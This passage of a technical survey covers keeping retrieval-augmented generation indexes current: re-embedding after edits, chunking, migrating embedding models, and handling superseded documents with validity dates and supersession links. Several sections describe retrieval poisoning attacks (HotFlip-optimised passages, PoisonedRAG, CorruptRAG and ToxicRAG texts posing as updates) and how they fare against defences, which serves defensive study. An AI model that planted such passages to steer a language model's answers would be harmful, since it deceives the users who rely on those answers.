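Skipping re-embedding is safe when the text is identical to the indexed version, because the same text gives the same vector. This rule avoided 49.2% of embeddings in aiohttp, where developers often reversed their edits, and 13.0% in click, but less than 3% in six other repositories. I estimate that the reduction over the whole benchmark would be small, because aiohttp has only 65 of the 2,366 functions. Skipping re-embedding after edits to comments was unsafe because, in click, it would have missed two of the eight functions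 that affected results.

If an operator postpones re-embedding a changed document, the system should still replace the stored text immediately. If a policy has a new hotel cap, for example, the language model then receives that cap whenever the search finds the policy, and the old vector can affect only the policy's rank. A signature check that covers both text and vector will report a mismatch until the system computes the new vector.

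### How chunking multiplies a small edit

The amount of text to re-embed depends on where the chunks begin and end. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English Wikipedia article in which an edit changed 0.13% of the text. The system had to re-embed 49% of the article with fixed-size windows and 8% with paragraph-first chunking.

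A small insertion can force a system to re-embed a whole document because it shifts the chunk boundaries. Suppose a text of twelve words, A to L, is split into the four-word chunks ABCD, EFGH and IJKL. If someone inserts X at the start, the chunks become XABC, DEFG, HIJK and L, so one added word changes every chunk. If the boundaries follow paragraphs instead, the later chunks usually stay the same. In a controlled test, Bian and colleagues inserted 1% of new text into five articles. With fixed-size chunks, the system had to re-embed everything when the insertion was at the start, but only about 12% when it was at the end.

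The main experiment used 120 pairs of successive Wikipedia revisions in English and Chinese. It also tested content-defined chunking, which places boundaries according to patterns in the nearby words. A vector could be reused only if every character of the chunk's text was unchanged. Bian and colleagues measured retrieval quality by checking whether the chunks that fit into 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) contained enough evidence to answer each question. The table covers the 116 articles that all three methods could process.

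| Chunking | English text re-embedded | English questions with evidence found | Chinese text re-embedded | Chinese questions with evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | 57% | 96.7% | 68% | 97.4% |
| Paragraph-first | 38% | 96.8% | 56% | 98.3% |
| Content-defined | 43% | 95.0% | 54% | 98.3% |

Paragraph-first chunking therefore saved a lot of work with no visible loss of retrieval quality, but the sample is too small to establish that the methods are equally good. For English, the 95% interval for the difference between paragraph-first chunking and fixed windows runs from −2.3 to +2.7 percentage points. Content-defined chunking could be up to 4.5 points worse than paragraph-first chunking. It also failed on four Chinese articles because the program needed spaces between words.

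Chunk length also affects how much text must be re-embedded after an edit. When Bian and colleagues raised the target for paragraph-first chunks from 400 to 448 tokens, the share of English text re-embedded rose from 38% to 46%. Longer chunks combine more paragraphs, so an edit can change how paragraphs are grouped further down the document. An operator should replay some real edits with a few settings before choosing one.

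### A month's cost

A hypothetical knowledge base has 5,000 documents, each split into 20 chunks of 300 tokens, for a total of 100,000 chunks. The embedding service charges $0.10 per million tokens, and staff make one small edit to each of 500 documents a month. The operator could rebuild the whole index every night for 30 nights, or compare hashes every night and embed only new chunks. Under either policy, an edit waits at most a day to reach the index.

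Bian and colleagues found that after small edits to English articles, a system had to re-embed 46% of the text with fixed windows and 25% with paragraph-first chunking. At those rates, 4,600 or 2,500 of the 10,000 chunks in the 500 edited documents would need re-embedding.

| Policy | Chunks embedded per month | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly rebuild | 3,000,000 | 900 million | $90 |
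| Nightly comparison, fixed windows | 4,600 | 1.38 million | $0.14 |
| Nightly comparison, paragraph-first | 2,500 | 0.75 million | $0.08 |

On an operator's own hardware, the nightly rebuilds would take about 77 hours a month at the speed Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured for BGE-M3 on a laptop, assuming texts of similar length. The comparison with paragraph-first chunking would take about four minutes of embedding, plus the time to read and hash the documents.

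Comparing hashes saves nearly all of the cost, and at this size the choice of chunking method saves six cents more. Leaving changed chunks stale to save money makes no sense here. Ranking changed chunks as in CIPBench is useful only when edits arrive faster than the system can embed them, for example on a small device or in a collection with millions of edits a day.

### From code to prose

The rule about identical text applies fully to prose, but a company would save little from it if its staff seldom restored old wording.

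The ranking results are less certain to carry over. A function usually keeps its name and boundaries when someone edits it, so the system can count its edits and match the new text to the old vector. When a policy is split into fixed-size windows, an insertion near the start shifts the text after it, so the new chunks no longer correspond to the old ones. An operator would have to count edits by paragraph or section instead, and nobody has tested whether those counts predict worse search results.

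The findings also depend on the embedding model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their measurements with two other models, the functions ranked similarly by how far their embeddings moved. But the sets of functions that affected retrieval results overlapped by only 23% on average with those of the original model. If the affected functions differ this much between models on the same code, a list of safe edits based on code is unlikely to be valid for company policies. The benchmark also includes only changes linked to issues, which may differ from ordinary maintenance.

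Tests on prose suggest that the share of vectors that can be reused varies widely with the type of document. Singh and Weems simulated edits to 21 books and could reuse 87 to 99.7% of vectors unless they rewrote the whole book. Their chunks do not cross chapter boundaries, so an edit to one chapter does not shift the text in later chapters' chunks. Bian and colleagues also tested revisions of 30 scientific papers, where even paragraph-first chunking required new vectors for 81% of the text. That figure is probably too high for clean documents, because the files had no paragraph boundaries and errors in text extraction may have looked like edits. Operators who extract text from PDF files should therefore check whether extracting the same file twice gives the same text before they rely on hashes.

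## Changing the embedding model

Editing documents makes a few vectors stale at a time, but replacing the embedding model makes every stored vector incompatible with new queries, even though no text has changed. Re-embedding a large collection can take days, so the operator has to decide how the system will answer questions in the meantime.

### Why one search cannot mix two models

Each embedding model learns its own arrangement of texts, and the components of its vectors have no meaning outside that arrangement. Suppose the old model places texts about hotels near (1, 0) and texts about parking near (0, 1), and the new model does the reverse. Either model works well alone. But if the new model embeds a question about hotels as (0, 1) and the index still holds the old vectors, the question has a cosine similarity of about 0 to a hotel policy and about 1 to a parking page.

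If the two models produce vectors with different numbers of components, the vectors can't be compared and the operator will notice the error. If the numbers match, the search runs normally but returns the wrong documents. The same thing happens when the operator has re-embedded only part of the index.

Two versions of one model can differ too. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, the researchers embedded a collection with version 1.5 of a model, then searched it with queries embedded by version 1.5 and by version 1. For the BGE model, the two sets of top ten results overlapped by 48 to 64%. For GTE, whose architecture had changed between versions, they did not overlap. An operator who uses a hosted embedding service should therefore find out whether the provider can change the model without notice.

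### Ways to migrate

The standard method is a parallel rebuild. It works like a full rebuild after edits, except that the operator fills the second index with the new model's vectors and tests it before switching. Users get the old model's results until the switch. However, the operator needs room for two indexes and has to embed the whole corpus before users benefit from the new model.

Embedding the whole collection again is cheap for most organisations. The hypothetical knowledge base of 100,000 chunks would cost $3. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* estimates that a collection of 138 million short documents would cost $166 to $1,079, depending on which of two OpenAI models the operator chooses, or take more than ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The alternatives are worth considering only for collections of about that size or larger, or for operators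 with little computing capacity.

One alternative is an adapter, a small function that converts the new model's query vectors into the old model's arrangement so that the old index can still be used. In *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025), the operator embeds a sample of documents, usually 20,000, with both models and fits a function g that minimises the average of |g(new vector) − old vector|². The simplest kind, called a Procrustes adapter, can only rotate or reflect the vectors. In the hotel example, it would swap the two components, turning (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the search would return the hotel policy again. More flexible kinds add a shift or a small neural network. Training takes a few minutes, and the conversion adds less than 10 microseconds to a query.

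The other alternative is window re-ranking, which works in four steps:

1. The old model embeds the question, and the old index returns a fairly long list of candidates, such as the top fifty. This list is the window.
2. The new model embeds the question and any candidates that it has not embedded before.
3. The system ranks the candidates by the new model's similarities, returns the best ten and keeps the new vectors.
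4. A background job embeds the remaining documents, including those that no question ever brings up.

The system must also search a small index of new vectors, because documents written during the migration have no old vector. Users wait longer while the new model embeds candidates, which took 31 to 187 milliseconds for fifty documents on one graphics processor, plus up to 665 milliseconds if a background batch was already running.

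### Does an adapter beat the old model?

Vejendla reports that adapters recover 95 to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding would give. The remaining loss could cancel the benefit of changing models, because the old model may also have reached 95% or more of that recall without an adapter.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, therefore compare adapters with the old model. They are the same group that built CIPBench. In their main example, an operator replaces the model MiniLM with bge-base in a collection of a million web passages, which raises Recall@10 from 0.8335 to 0.8805. The old model already achieves

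0.8335 / 0.8805 = 94.7%

of the new model's recall, so an adapter has to exceed 94.7% to be worth using. The Procrustes adapter reached 46.8%, and the best of five families of adapter reached 64%, which is a Recall@10 of about 0.56. Users would have been much better off with the old model.

The smaller the upgrade, the harder the requirement is to meet. The table shows five of the fifteen model pairs.

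| Upgrade | Share of new model's recall an adapter must exceed | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7% | 64% |
| bge-small to bge-base | 98.3% | 78% |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.1% | 86% |
| CodeSage small to base (program code) | 99.9% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to 8B | 95.4% | 96% |

An adapter beat the old model only in the last pair, where both models belong to the same family. Its advantage was at most 0.0044, less than the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting.

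An adapter changes only the query, so the document vectors still come from the old model. If the old model placed two hotel policies at almost the same point, no adapter can separate them, however well it is trained, even if the new model can tell them apart.

The two papers also define a correct result differently. Zhao and colleagues count passages that people had judged relevant, while Vejendla counts whatever the new model finds, so a high score means that the adapter's results closely match the new model's. But Vejendla trains adapters to reproduce the old model's vectors. A perfect adapter would return exactly the old model's results, and could hardly score 99% unless the two models already agreed on nearly everything. The models in Zhao and colleagues' ten main text pairs did not agree that closely, since 11 to 29% of the new model's top ten results were outside the old model's top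 fifty. Vejendla's queries were also whole documents of the same kind as those in the index, whereas the web passages had to answer short questions. The 95 to 99% may therefore be accurate for that test without applying to a question-answering system.

Vejendla's computation figures also need caution. Vejendla claims that an adapter reduces computation more than a hundredfold, based on an estimate that embedding a million documents takes about 100 hours on a graphics processor. Another table in the paper lists 30 to 60 minutes for embedding a million documents and one to two minutes for training the adapter, which implies a 15- to 60-fold reduction.

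An adapter could still help an operator who can no longer embed new questions with the old model, for instance because a hosted service has withdrawn it. Vejendla lists the loss of the old model as an obstacle to training an adapter, but the index already holds the old vectors of the sampled documents. Unless the database returns only compressed copies of these vectors, the operator would just have to embed the same documents with the new model. The operator could then use the adapter until a parallel rebuild is finished, or use it to supply the candidates for window re-ranking.

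### The bill that reuse only postpones

Neither alternative reduces the number of new embeddings needed to finish the migration, because an operator can retire the old index only when every document has a vector from the new model. Reusing the old index changes when the operator computes these embeddings and how good the results are until then. Vejendla acknowledges this too, describing the computation as deferred. The operator can avoid the work only by leaving the migration unfinished and running both models and the old index indefinitely, an option that Zhao and colleagues did not study.

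They compared strategies by replaying the same stream of questions through each one. The table gives the results for the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base after the system had answered all the test questions. The quality figure averages all answers up to that point.

| Strategy | Recall@10 during migration | Share of collection embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel rebuild | 0.8335 | 3% |
| Window of 25 | 0.8703 | 15% |
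| Window of 50 | 0.8782 | 26% |
| Window of 25 plus candidates from a word search | 0.8808 | 84% |

With a window of fifty, users got nearly all the benefit of the new model after a quarter of the work. Adding candidates from BM25, a standard word-matching method, raised quality slightly but meant doing most of the embedding earlier. The rebuild looks slow here partly because questions were assumed to arrive quickly compared with the speed of the background job.

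### Estimating the early cost

An operator can limit this early cost in advance with three numbers: the window size K′, the number of documents N and the number of questions m. If every document were equally likely to appear in a window, one question would miss a given document with probability 1 − K′/N, and m independent questions would all miss it with probability (1 − K′/N)^m. The expected share of the collection that the new model has to embed for those questions is therefore

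1 − (1 − K′/N)^m

In the main example, K′ is 50, N is 1,000,000 and m, the number of questions in the stream, is 6,980. K′/N is 0.00005, so the formula gives 1 − 0.99995⁶⁹⁸⁰ = 0.2946, or about 29% of the collection.

Real documents are not equally likely to appear, but Zhao and colleagues prove that this can only lower the expected share of documents the system embeds. With four documents, a window of one and two questions, the formula gives 1 − (3/4)² = 44% if each document is equally likely to fill the window. If the same document fills it both times, the system embeds only 25%. Popular documents make windows overlap, so the system embeds fewer documents. The measured shares in the main experiments were 25.4 to 26.5%, so the formula overstated the share by 11 to 16%.

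The operator can get a more exact figure by running past questions through the old index and counting the distinct documents in their windows. This took less than three minutes for a million passages and required no embedding with the new model. In the replays, the count was correct to within 50 documents. Neither method counts whatever the background job embeds in the meantime.

The formula also shows when window re-ranking is pointless. In the hypothetical knowledge base of 100,000 chunks, a window of fifty could require embedding up to 63% of the chunks after 2,000 questions and 99% after 10,000. A busy help desk would reach that point within weeks, so the operator might as well rebuild the index. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case in a collection of 45,773 program functions, where the windows for 43,730 queries left out only 12 functions even at a window size of 25.

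### Measuring the benefit on the working index

Before choosing a strategy, an operator should check whether the new model is better than the old one. In one of the text pairs, the new model scored 0.0009 lower. Zhao and colleagues recommend an ordinary rebuild, or no upgrade, when the improvement is so small that the operator would not notice losing it. Otherwise they recommend window re-ranking with the smallest window that keeps nearly all of the new model's quality.

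Measurements of that quality on a small sample of the collection may not hold for the full collection. Zhao and colleagues repeated three upgrades on all 8,841,823 passages from which they had drawn their sample of one million.

| Upgrade | Gain in Recall@10, 1 million passages | Gain in Recall@10, 8.8 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| bge-small to bge-base | 0.0154 | 0.0099 |
| MiniLM to bge-small | 0.0317 | 0.0545 |

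The gain shrank in one case and grew in the other, so no fixed correction would work. Window sizes did not carry over either. In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the recall lost by using a window of 25 rose from 0.0094 to 0.0223, and the operator would have needed a window of 50. A larger collection has more passages that resemble the right one, and two models can differ in how well they distinguish it from the others.

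The cost estimates did carry over. The number of documents in the windows grew by only about a quarter while the collection grew almost ninefold, so the share of the work done early fell from about 26% to less than 4%. When the group also measured quality on the full index, its predictions of cost, quality and best strategy held in all three upgrades.

These results come from replays of recorded questions, not from a service with real users. In the main experiments, every question was equally likely to be asked. When the group made some questions far more popular than others, the planned strategy was still best in 32 of 36 replays. Most questions also had only one passage marked as relevant, so a model that found a different good passage got no credit.

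### Does a new model disrupt planted text?

Changing the embedding model changes every vector in the index, including those of planted documents. Whether those documents still rank high depends on how the attacker made them rank high in the first place.

Some attackers optimise text against one particular embedding model. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) describes an attack that starts with 50-token passages and replaces tokens over 5,000 steps. The method, called HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to identify which replacements would raise a passage's similarity to a group of questions. The result is usually a meaningless string of word fragments, often from several languages, which ranks high because of peculiarities in how that model embeds text.

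Such passages rarely work on another model. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that they generally failed to transfer and suggested that they depend too heavily on the original model's gradients. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested this with eight models and three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The researchers added 50 optimised passages to each collection and counted the questions for which at least one appeared in the top twenty results. The table shows the results for four of the models when the passages were optimised against the model in use.

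| Model in use | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE (7 billion parameters) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers used passages optimised against a different model, the rate was below 1% for every combination. Switching models would therefore remove nearly all such passages from the results. The protection lasts only until the attacker optimises new passages against the new model. An attacker without access to the new model could train an imitation of it and optimise against the imitation, but the researchers did not test this.

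The table suggests that the choice of model matters more than whether the operator changes it. An operator who moved from GTE to Contriever would become far more exposed to this attack. Contriever is vulnerable partly because it ranks by the dot product q · d, without dividing by the vectors' lengths as cosine similarity does. An attacker can raise a passage's score just by making its vector longer.

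Other planted text ranks high because it resembles the question. In the simplest version of PoisonedRAG, each planted passage repeats the question and then gives the false answer. The page that states a hotel cap of 500 euros also matches questions about hotel caps because it covers the same subject. A good embedding model should place such texts close to the question, so a better model may rank them just as high.

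The evidence on changing the embedding model is incomplete. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), researchers made passages with one embedding model, GTR-base, and tested them on two others and on BM25. The paper attributes matches with other retrievers mainly to important words from the question, which the passages usually contained. Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased the question in the planted text, and an average of 4.97 of the five passages still reached the top fifty on Natural Questions, as did all five on HotpotQA. They used only Contriever, so their test shows that the attack survives rewording but not whether it survives a change of model.

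Re-embedding the documents with a new model removes altered vectors, but so does re-embedding them with the old one. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes changing the model as effective in principle but too expensive to do often, and reports no test of it. The operator should still verify the old vectors before deleting the old index.

### Several models at once, or in rotation

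If optimised text works on only one model, a system could use two and accept a passage only if it ranks high under both. The transfer results suggest that this would stop most passages optimised against a single model. But it would also discard genuine passages, because 11 to 29% of one model's top ten lay outside another's top fifty in the migration study. A passage that simply resembles the question would probably rank high under both models.

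Bin Munir and colleagues use a second model differently in their defence. After Contriever retrieves fifty passages, MiniLM embeds them again, and the system sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest. To test whether the second model helped, the researchers replaced MiniLM with Contriever. Against paraphrased planted text, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever. On HotpotQA, the rates were 44% and 53% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a test with 100 questions could easily miss a real difference of nine points. The researchers conclude that most of the defence's measured benefit came from a separate filter that checks passages for the question's wording.

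The comparison does not show whether a second model would help against optimised text, where the transfer results give most reason to expect a benefit. Grouping passages with MiniLM reduced the success rate of HotFlip attacks from about 74% to 57%, but the researchers do not report the same test using Contriever instead.

Bin Munir and colleagues suggest combining several second models or rotating them, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a particular one, but they tested neither, and none of the transfer studies measured rotation as a defence. Rotating the second model would take fairly little compute because it embeds only fifty passages per question. Rotating the main model would require a complete set of vectors for each model, and an attacker could respond by planting a separate batch of passages for every model in the rotation. The 500-euro page would need no changes. Better retrieval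 is therefore a good reason for an operator to change models, but no measurements support changing them as protection against planted text.

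## Handling genuine documents that are out of date

The 2023 edition of the company's hotel policy can pass every signature and vector check and still be out of date. It caps hotel costs at 120 euros a night, but the 2026 edition raised the cap to 150, so an employee who asks about the cap today could get the wrong answer if the system retrieves the 2023 edition.

Similarity search does little to help choose between the editions because, as Patil found, changing a number hardly affects an embedding. The operator therefore has to store information about time with each document and use it in the search.

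### Dates, periods and links

A publication date records when the issuer released a document. A validity period is the time during which the content applies. A supersession link connects a document to the one that replaced it.

| Item | Fields in the record | Use in the search | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | published | Ranks newer documents higher | Whether an older document still applies |
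| Validity period | valid_from, valid_to | Removes documents that do not apply on a given date | Which document applies instead |
| Supersession link | superseded_by | Leads from an old document to its replacement | When the change took effect, unless the link has a date |

To answer a question about date t, the system keeps only documents for which

valid_from ≤ t < valid_to

and treats an empty valid_to as "no known end". Suppose the travel office published the 2026 edition on 1 December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. For a hotel stay on 15 December, the filter keeps the 2023 edition and gives the correct cap of 120 euros. A rule that picks the newest document would give 150.

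Every chunk inherits these fields from its document. Changing them does not require re-embedding unless the embedded text includes the dates.

A publisher rarely knows a document's end date when signing it, and adding the date later would invalidate the signature. The publisher can instead sign a separate record that contains the hashes of the old and new editions and the date of the change. If an amendment replaces only one section, the record should name that section so that the filter doesn't remove the rest of the document, which still applies.

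### What one outdated document does to an answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a doctrine under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each case has a question, a current answer and an answer that used to be correct, with both answers taken from official sources that carry a date.

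The researchers first asked each model the question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a one-sentence summary of the old guidance and its year, and counted how often it no longer gave the correct answer. In medicine, this happened for 30% of the 53 questions Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly and 37% of the 51 Qwen2.5-7B had, although nothing in the prompt told the models to follow the document. In the other three subjects, the rates were 15 to 17% for Llama and 29 to 44% for Qwen.

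When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the medical rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG prompts include a similar instruction to keep the model from relying on old training data, which is useful when the document is current. With current documents, the six models in a related test corrected 97 to 100% of the medical answers they had not got right without a document. Weakening the instruction would therefore reduce the harm from outdated documents but also the benefit from current ones.

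GPT-5.5, a more capable model, was also vulnerable. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that the model had got right without one, along with 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. This test appears to have used the instruction to follow the document, so its results are not comparable with the 30% and 37% figures.

The experiment skipped the search and gave the model only the outdated text. In practice, a search may return both the outdated and current versions. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with a benchmark of 96,124 questions, which they built by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed. The prompts included the current date, the date of each passage's last edit and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

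The table compares two sets of three passages. The first set contains the current passage and two on a similar subject that do not answer the question. In the second set, an outdated passage replaces one of those two. Harmful answers are those that are incorrect or misleading, which excludes replies of "I don't know".

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
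|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

Including the correct passage in the prompt, even with dates beside it, was not enough to ensure a correct answer. Models did worst when the search returned only the outdated passage. They often gave confident wrong answers in that case, but were more likely to respond that they did not know when the search returned neither version. An operator who has not yet indexed the new hotel policy should still exclude the old one from searches about current policy.

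The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. Llama 70B was correct 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, at 64%, than with the newest first, at 41%. An operator therefore needs to test the order with the model in use, and again after changing models.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle mixed evidence better. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they resembled the current passages more closely than most outdated documents would.

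### Why an end date works better than a publication date

Ahmed and colleagues tested what information a model needs to stop relying on an old document. They took 50 cases with a known date of change and showed four models the same old text twice, first with a question dated when the old answer was still right, then with the question dated after the change. Some versions of the prompt also included a sentence or a small table giving the date when the old guidance stopped applying.

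The next table shows how much less often each model chose the old answer after the change than before it. A model that always switched correctly would score 100 percentage points, and one that ignored the dates would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
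| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The two large models switched correctly in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases with dates alone, and in 47 to 50 with an explicit end date.

Dates alone gave a poor result partly because a document's age doesn't show whether it has been replaced. A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2026. Only a model that already knew about the change could have switched reliably. The practical lesson for operators is to record when a document stops being valid and to put that date next to any old document that reaches the prompt.

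Asking the model to work out a document's status is not an adequate substitute. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B was uncertain about 76 of the outdated texts. Llama's correct labels for the outdated texts also did not ensure current answers. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of 53 questions.

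### Ranking by date

An operator who has publication dates but no validity periods can rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues took the four best matches for each question and scored them with

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × bonus

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing something earlier, and 0 otherwise.

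Suppose an index covers 2020 to 2026. The 2023 hotel policy has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.5, so it scores 0.65. The 2026 edition has a similarity of 0.78 and a recency of 1, so it scores 0.89 and ranks first. But a fire-safety rule from 2020 that is still in force scores only 0.475, despite a similarity of 0.95. A loosely related page from 2026 with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.70 and would rank above it.

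The researchers tested the formula on questions about law and medicine with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, using an index with one current and two outdated documents per question. With accurate dates, the formula reduced the share of answers that outdated documents made wrong by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, from 61–70% to 53–61%, so most answers were still wrong. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4-point reduction to a 1-point increase. With incorrect dates, the system never selected the current document.

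Ouyang and colleagues found a different drawback when they lowered the scores of older documents in a word-based search engine. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%, probably because a page can be current without a recent edit. A date rule penalises such pages along with the outdated ones, while a filter on validity periods removes only the outdated ones.

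### Following the link to the replacement

A filter can remove an outdated document but cannot ensure that the search finds its replacement, which may use quite different words. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in the programming library lodash is still unpatched. The original warning closely matches the question, but the release note announcing the fix describes a new version and ranks 420th among about 2,300 documents.

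The remedy has three steps:

1. Search as usual.
2. For each result, follow its supersession links and add the documents that replaced it, up to the end of the chain.
3. Remove every document that has a replacement.

If the search finds a 2020 hotel policy, the system follows the links through the 2023 edition to the 2026 edition and gives the model only the 2026 edition. Bacellar shows that a system which ranks by relevance alone can fail however good its embedding model is, because the replacement document may not resemble the question. In one test with 159 security warnings, an embedding model with 335 million parameters did worse than one with 22 million.

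Bacellar tested a two-stage version of this method on three collections. The table shows how often the controlling document was among the top five results.

| Collection | Embedding search | Search plus lookup of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Security warnings and their fixes | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| Drug records of the US regulator, the FDA | 6.4% | 77.4% |

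When GPT-4o-mini answered the security questions with the ordinary search, it wrongly claimed in 39% of cases that no fix existed. With the two-stage search, this fell to 16%.

These gains depend on having the links. None of the 159 release notes contained the identification number of the flaw it fixed, so the system found each fix through data that already paired it with the warning. A word search placed the warning in the top five for 97.5% of the questions, the same as the success rate of the whole method. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a complete set of links, but not how easily an operator could build one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar second-hand result, in which VersionRAG, a system that stores documents in a graph of their versions, answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with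 58% for plain RAG.

Without links, a system that chooses the newest document on a subject can choose one that does not replace the older document. For example, a 2026 page about the hotel loyalty programme is newer than the hotel policy but does not replace it. Bacellar measured this problem in a synthetic collection of records about employees' share trading. When unrelated records concerned the same employee and share, choosing by time alone succeeded on 65.2% of the hardest questions. Rules about which kinds of record can replace others raised this to 77.6%.

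### Removing superseded facts before the search

An operator can also apply supersession to single facts. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that extracts each fact as a subject, a relation and a value. From the hotel policy, it would extract "hotel policy, nightly cap, 120 euros". When a later text gives 150 euros for the same subject and relation, the system enters an end date in the old fact's valid_to field and links the old fact to the new one. Searches then cover only facts that are still valid.

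Yadav avoids using similarity to detect such changes, and similarity would be a poor test. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, contradictory facts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for restatements of the same fact, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

The tests covered renamed functions, changed settings, new software versions and redesigned programming interfaces. Each scenario had two sentences that differed only in one value and didn't include words such as "old" or "current". The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model gave the outdated value when it had to answer.

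| Type of change | Ordinary RAG | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 40% | 3% |
| Changed settings | 35% | 0% |
| New software versions | 15% | 0% |
| Redesigned interfaces | 35% | 0% |

The rate for software versions was probably lower because a model can guess that the higher number is newer. When the models could decline to answer, ordinary RAG was correct in 20 to 43% of cases and MemStrata in 95 to 100%. Without the supersession rule, MemStrata's average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, so the rule accounts for nearly all the improvement. On facts that had not changed, MemStrata scored about the same as ordinary RAG.

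Each test had only 20 to 30 scenarios, all about software and written to a template. The system recognised about 97% of the changes in these templated sentences but only about 44% in a messier set, which Yadav excluded from the results. A company policy with several amounts and exceptions in one paragraph is closer to the messier set. Yadav works for the company that develops MemStrata, although the test materials are public.

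The tests treated the last statement to arrive as the most recent. If an operator re-imported an archive, the 2023 hotel cap would therefore replace the 2026 one. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a cap of 500 euros. Ordinary RAG can still retrieve the genuine cap alongside the planted one, but if the latest statement always replaces earlier ones, the model never sees the genuine cap. Yadav did not test this attack.

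### False answers that pose as updates

Attackers already exploit the preference for recent information. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that needs one planted text per question. The text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated and claims that the latest data support the attacker's answer. In a second version, a language model rewrites this text into a fluent statement that can also affect answers to related questions. The attack outperformed earlier ones on three question sets.

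The ToxicRAG attack by Lu and colleagues adds a reason for the supposed change. Its text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes an invented event that overturned it, and names several authorities that support a new answer. In the paper's example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that an actor long credited with a film role did not play it. A reader who knows that facts change would find nothing odd in the form of such a text.

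A date can influence a model even when the text stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them. All seven ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. The average date in the top half of the results became about four to fifteen months more recent, depending on the model and the question set. This is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that dates alone rarely make a model abandon an old answer. A date can affect which of two passages a model prefers, but it doesn't show whether the older one still applies.

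The system must take dates and supersession links from verified records, never from a document's own wording. The ranking formula of Ahmed and colleagues breaks this rule because a planted text could receive its bonus by claiming to replace an earlier one. File dates are also unreliable, even without an attacker, because converting a 2023 policy to a new format in 2026 can give the file a 2026 modification date.

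For the hotel policy, the system should accept a supersession link only if the travel office signed it or a named person with authority over travel rules confirmed it. A valid signature from the catering department should not be enough. Software may search new documents for phrases such as "replaces the 2023 edition", but it should pass any matches to the responsible person as suggestions and leave the old document in force until that person decides.

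Even if no document is forged, a forged link can hide the current fire-safety rule and leave nothing in its place, so links need the same protection as documents. If nobody knows whether a document still applies, the operator should mark its status as unknown, because an empty valid_to field would make an abandoned page look like a permanent rule.

### Questions about the past

Deleting every superseded document would remove outdated answers about the present, but it would also prevent some correct answers about the past. An employee who claims expenses for a trip in March 2024 needs the cap of 120 euros that applied then. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish questions that name a time, such as who was US president in 2023, from those that implicitly ask about the present. In all 50 cases in the date experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the old text was the right source for the earlier date.

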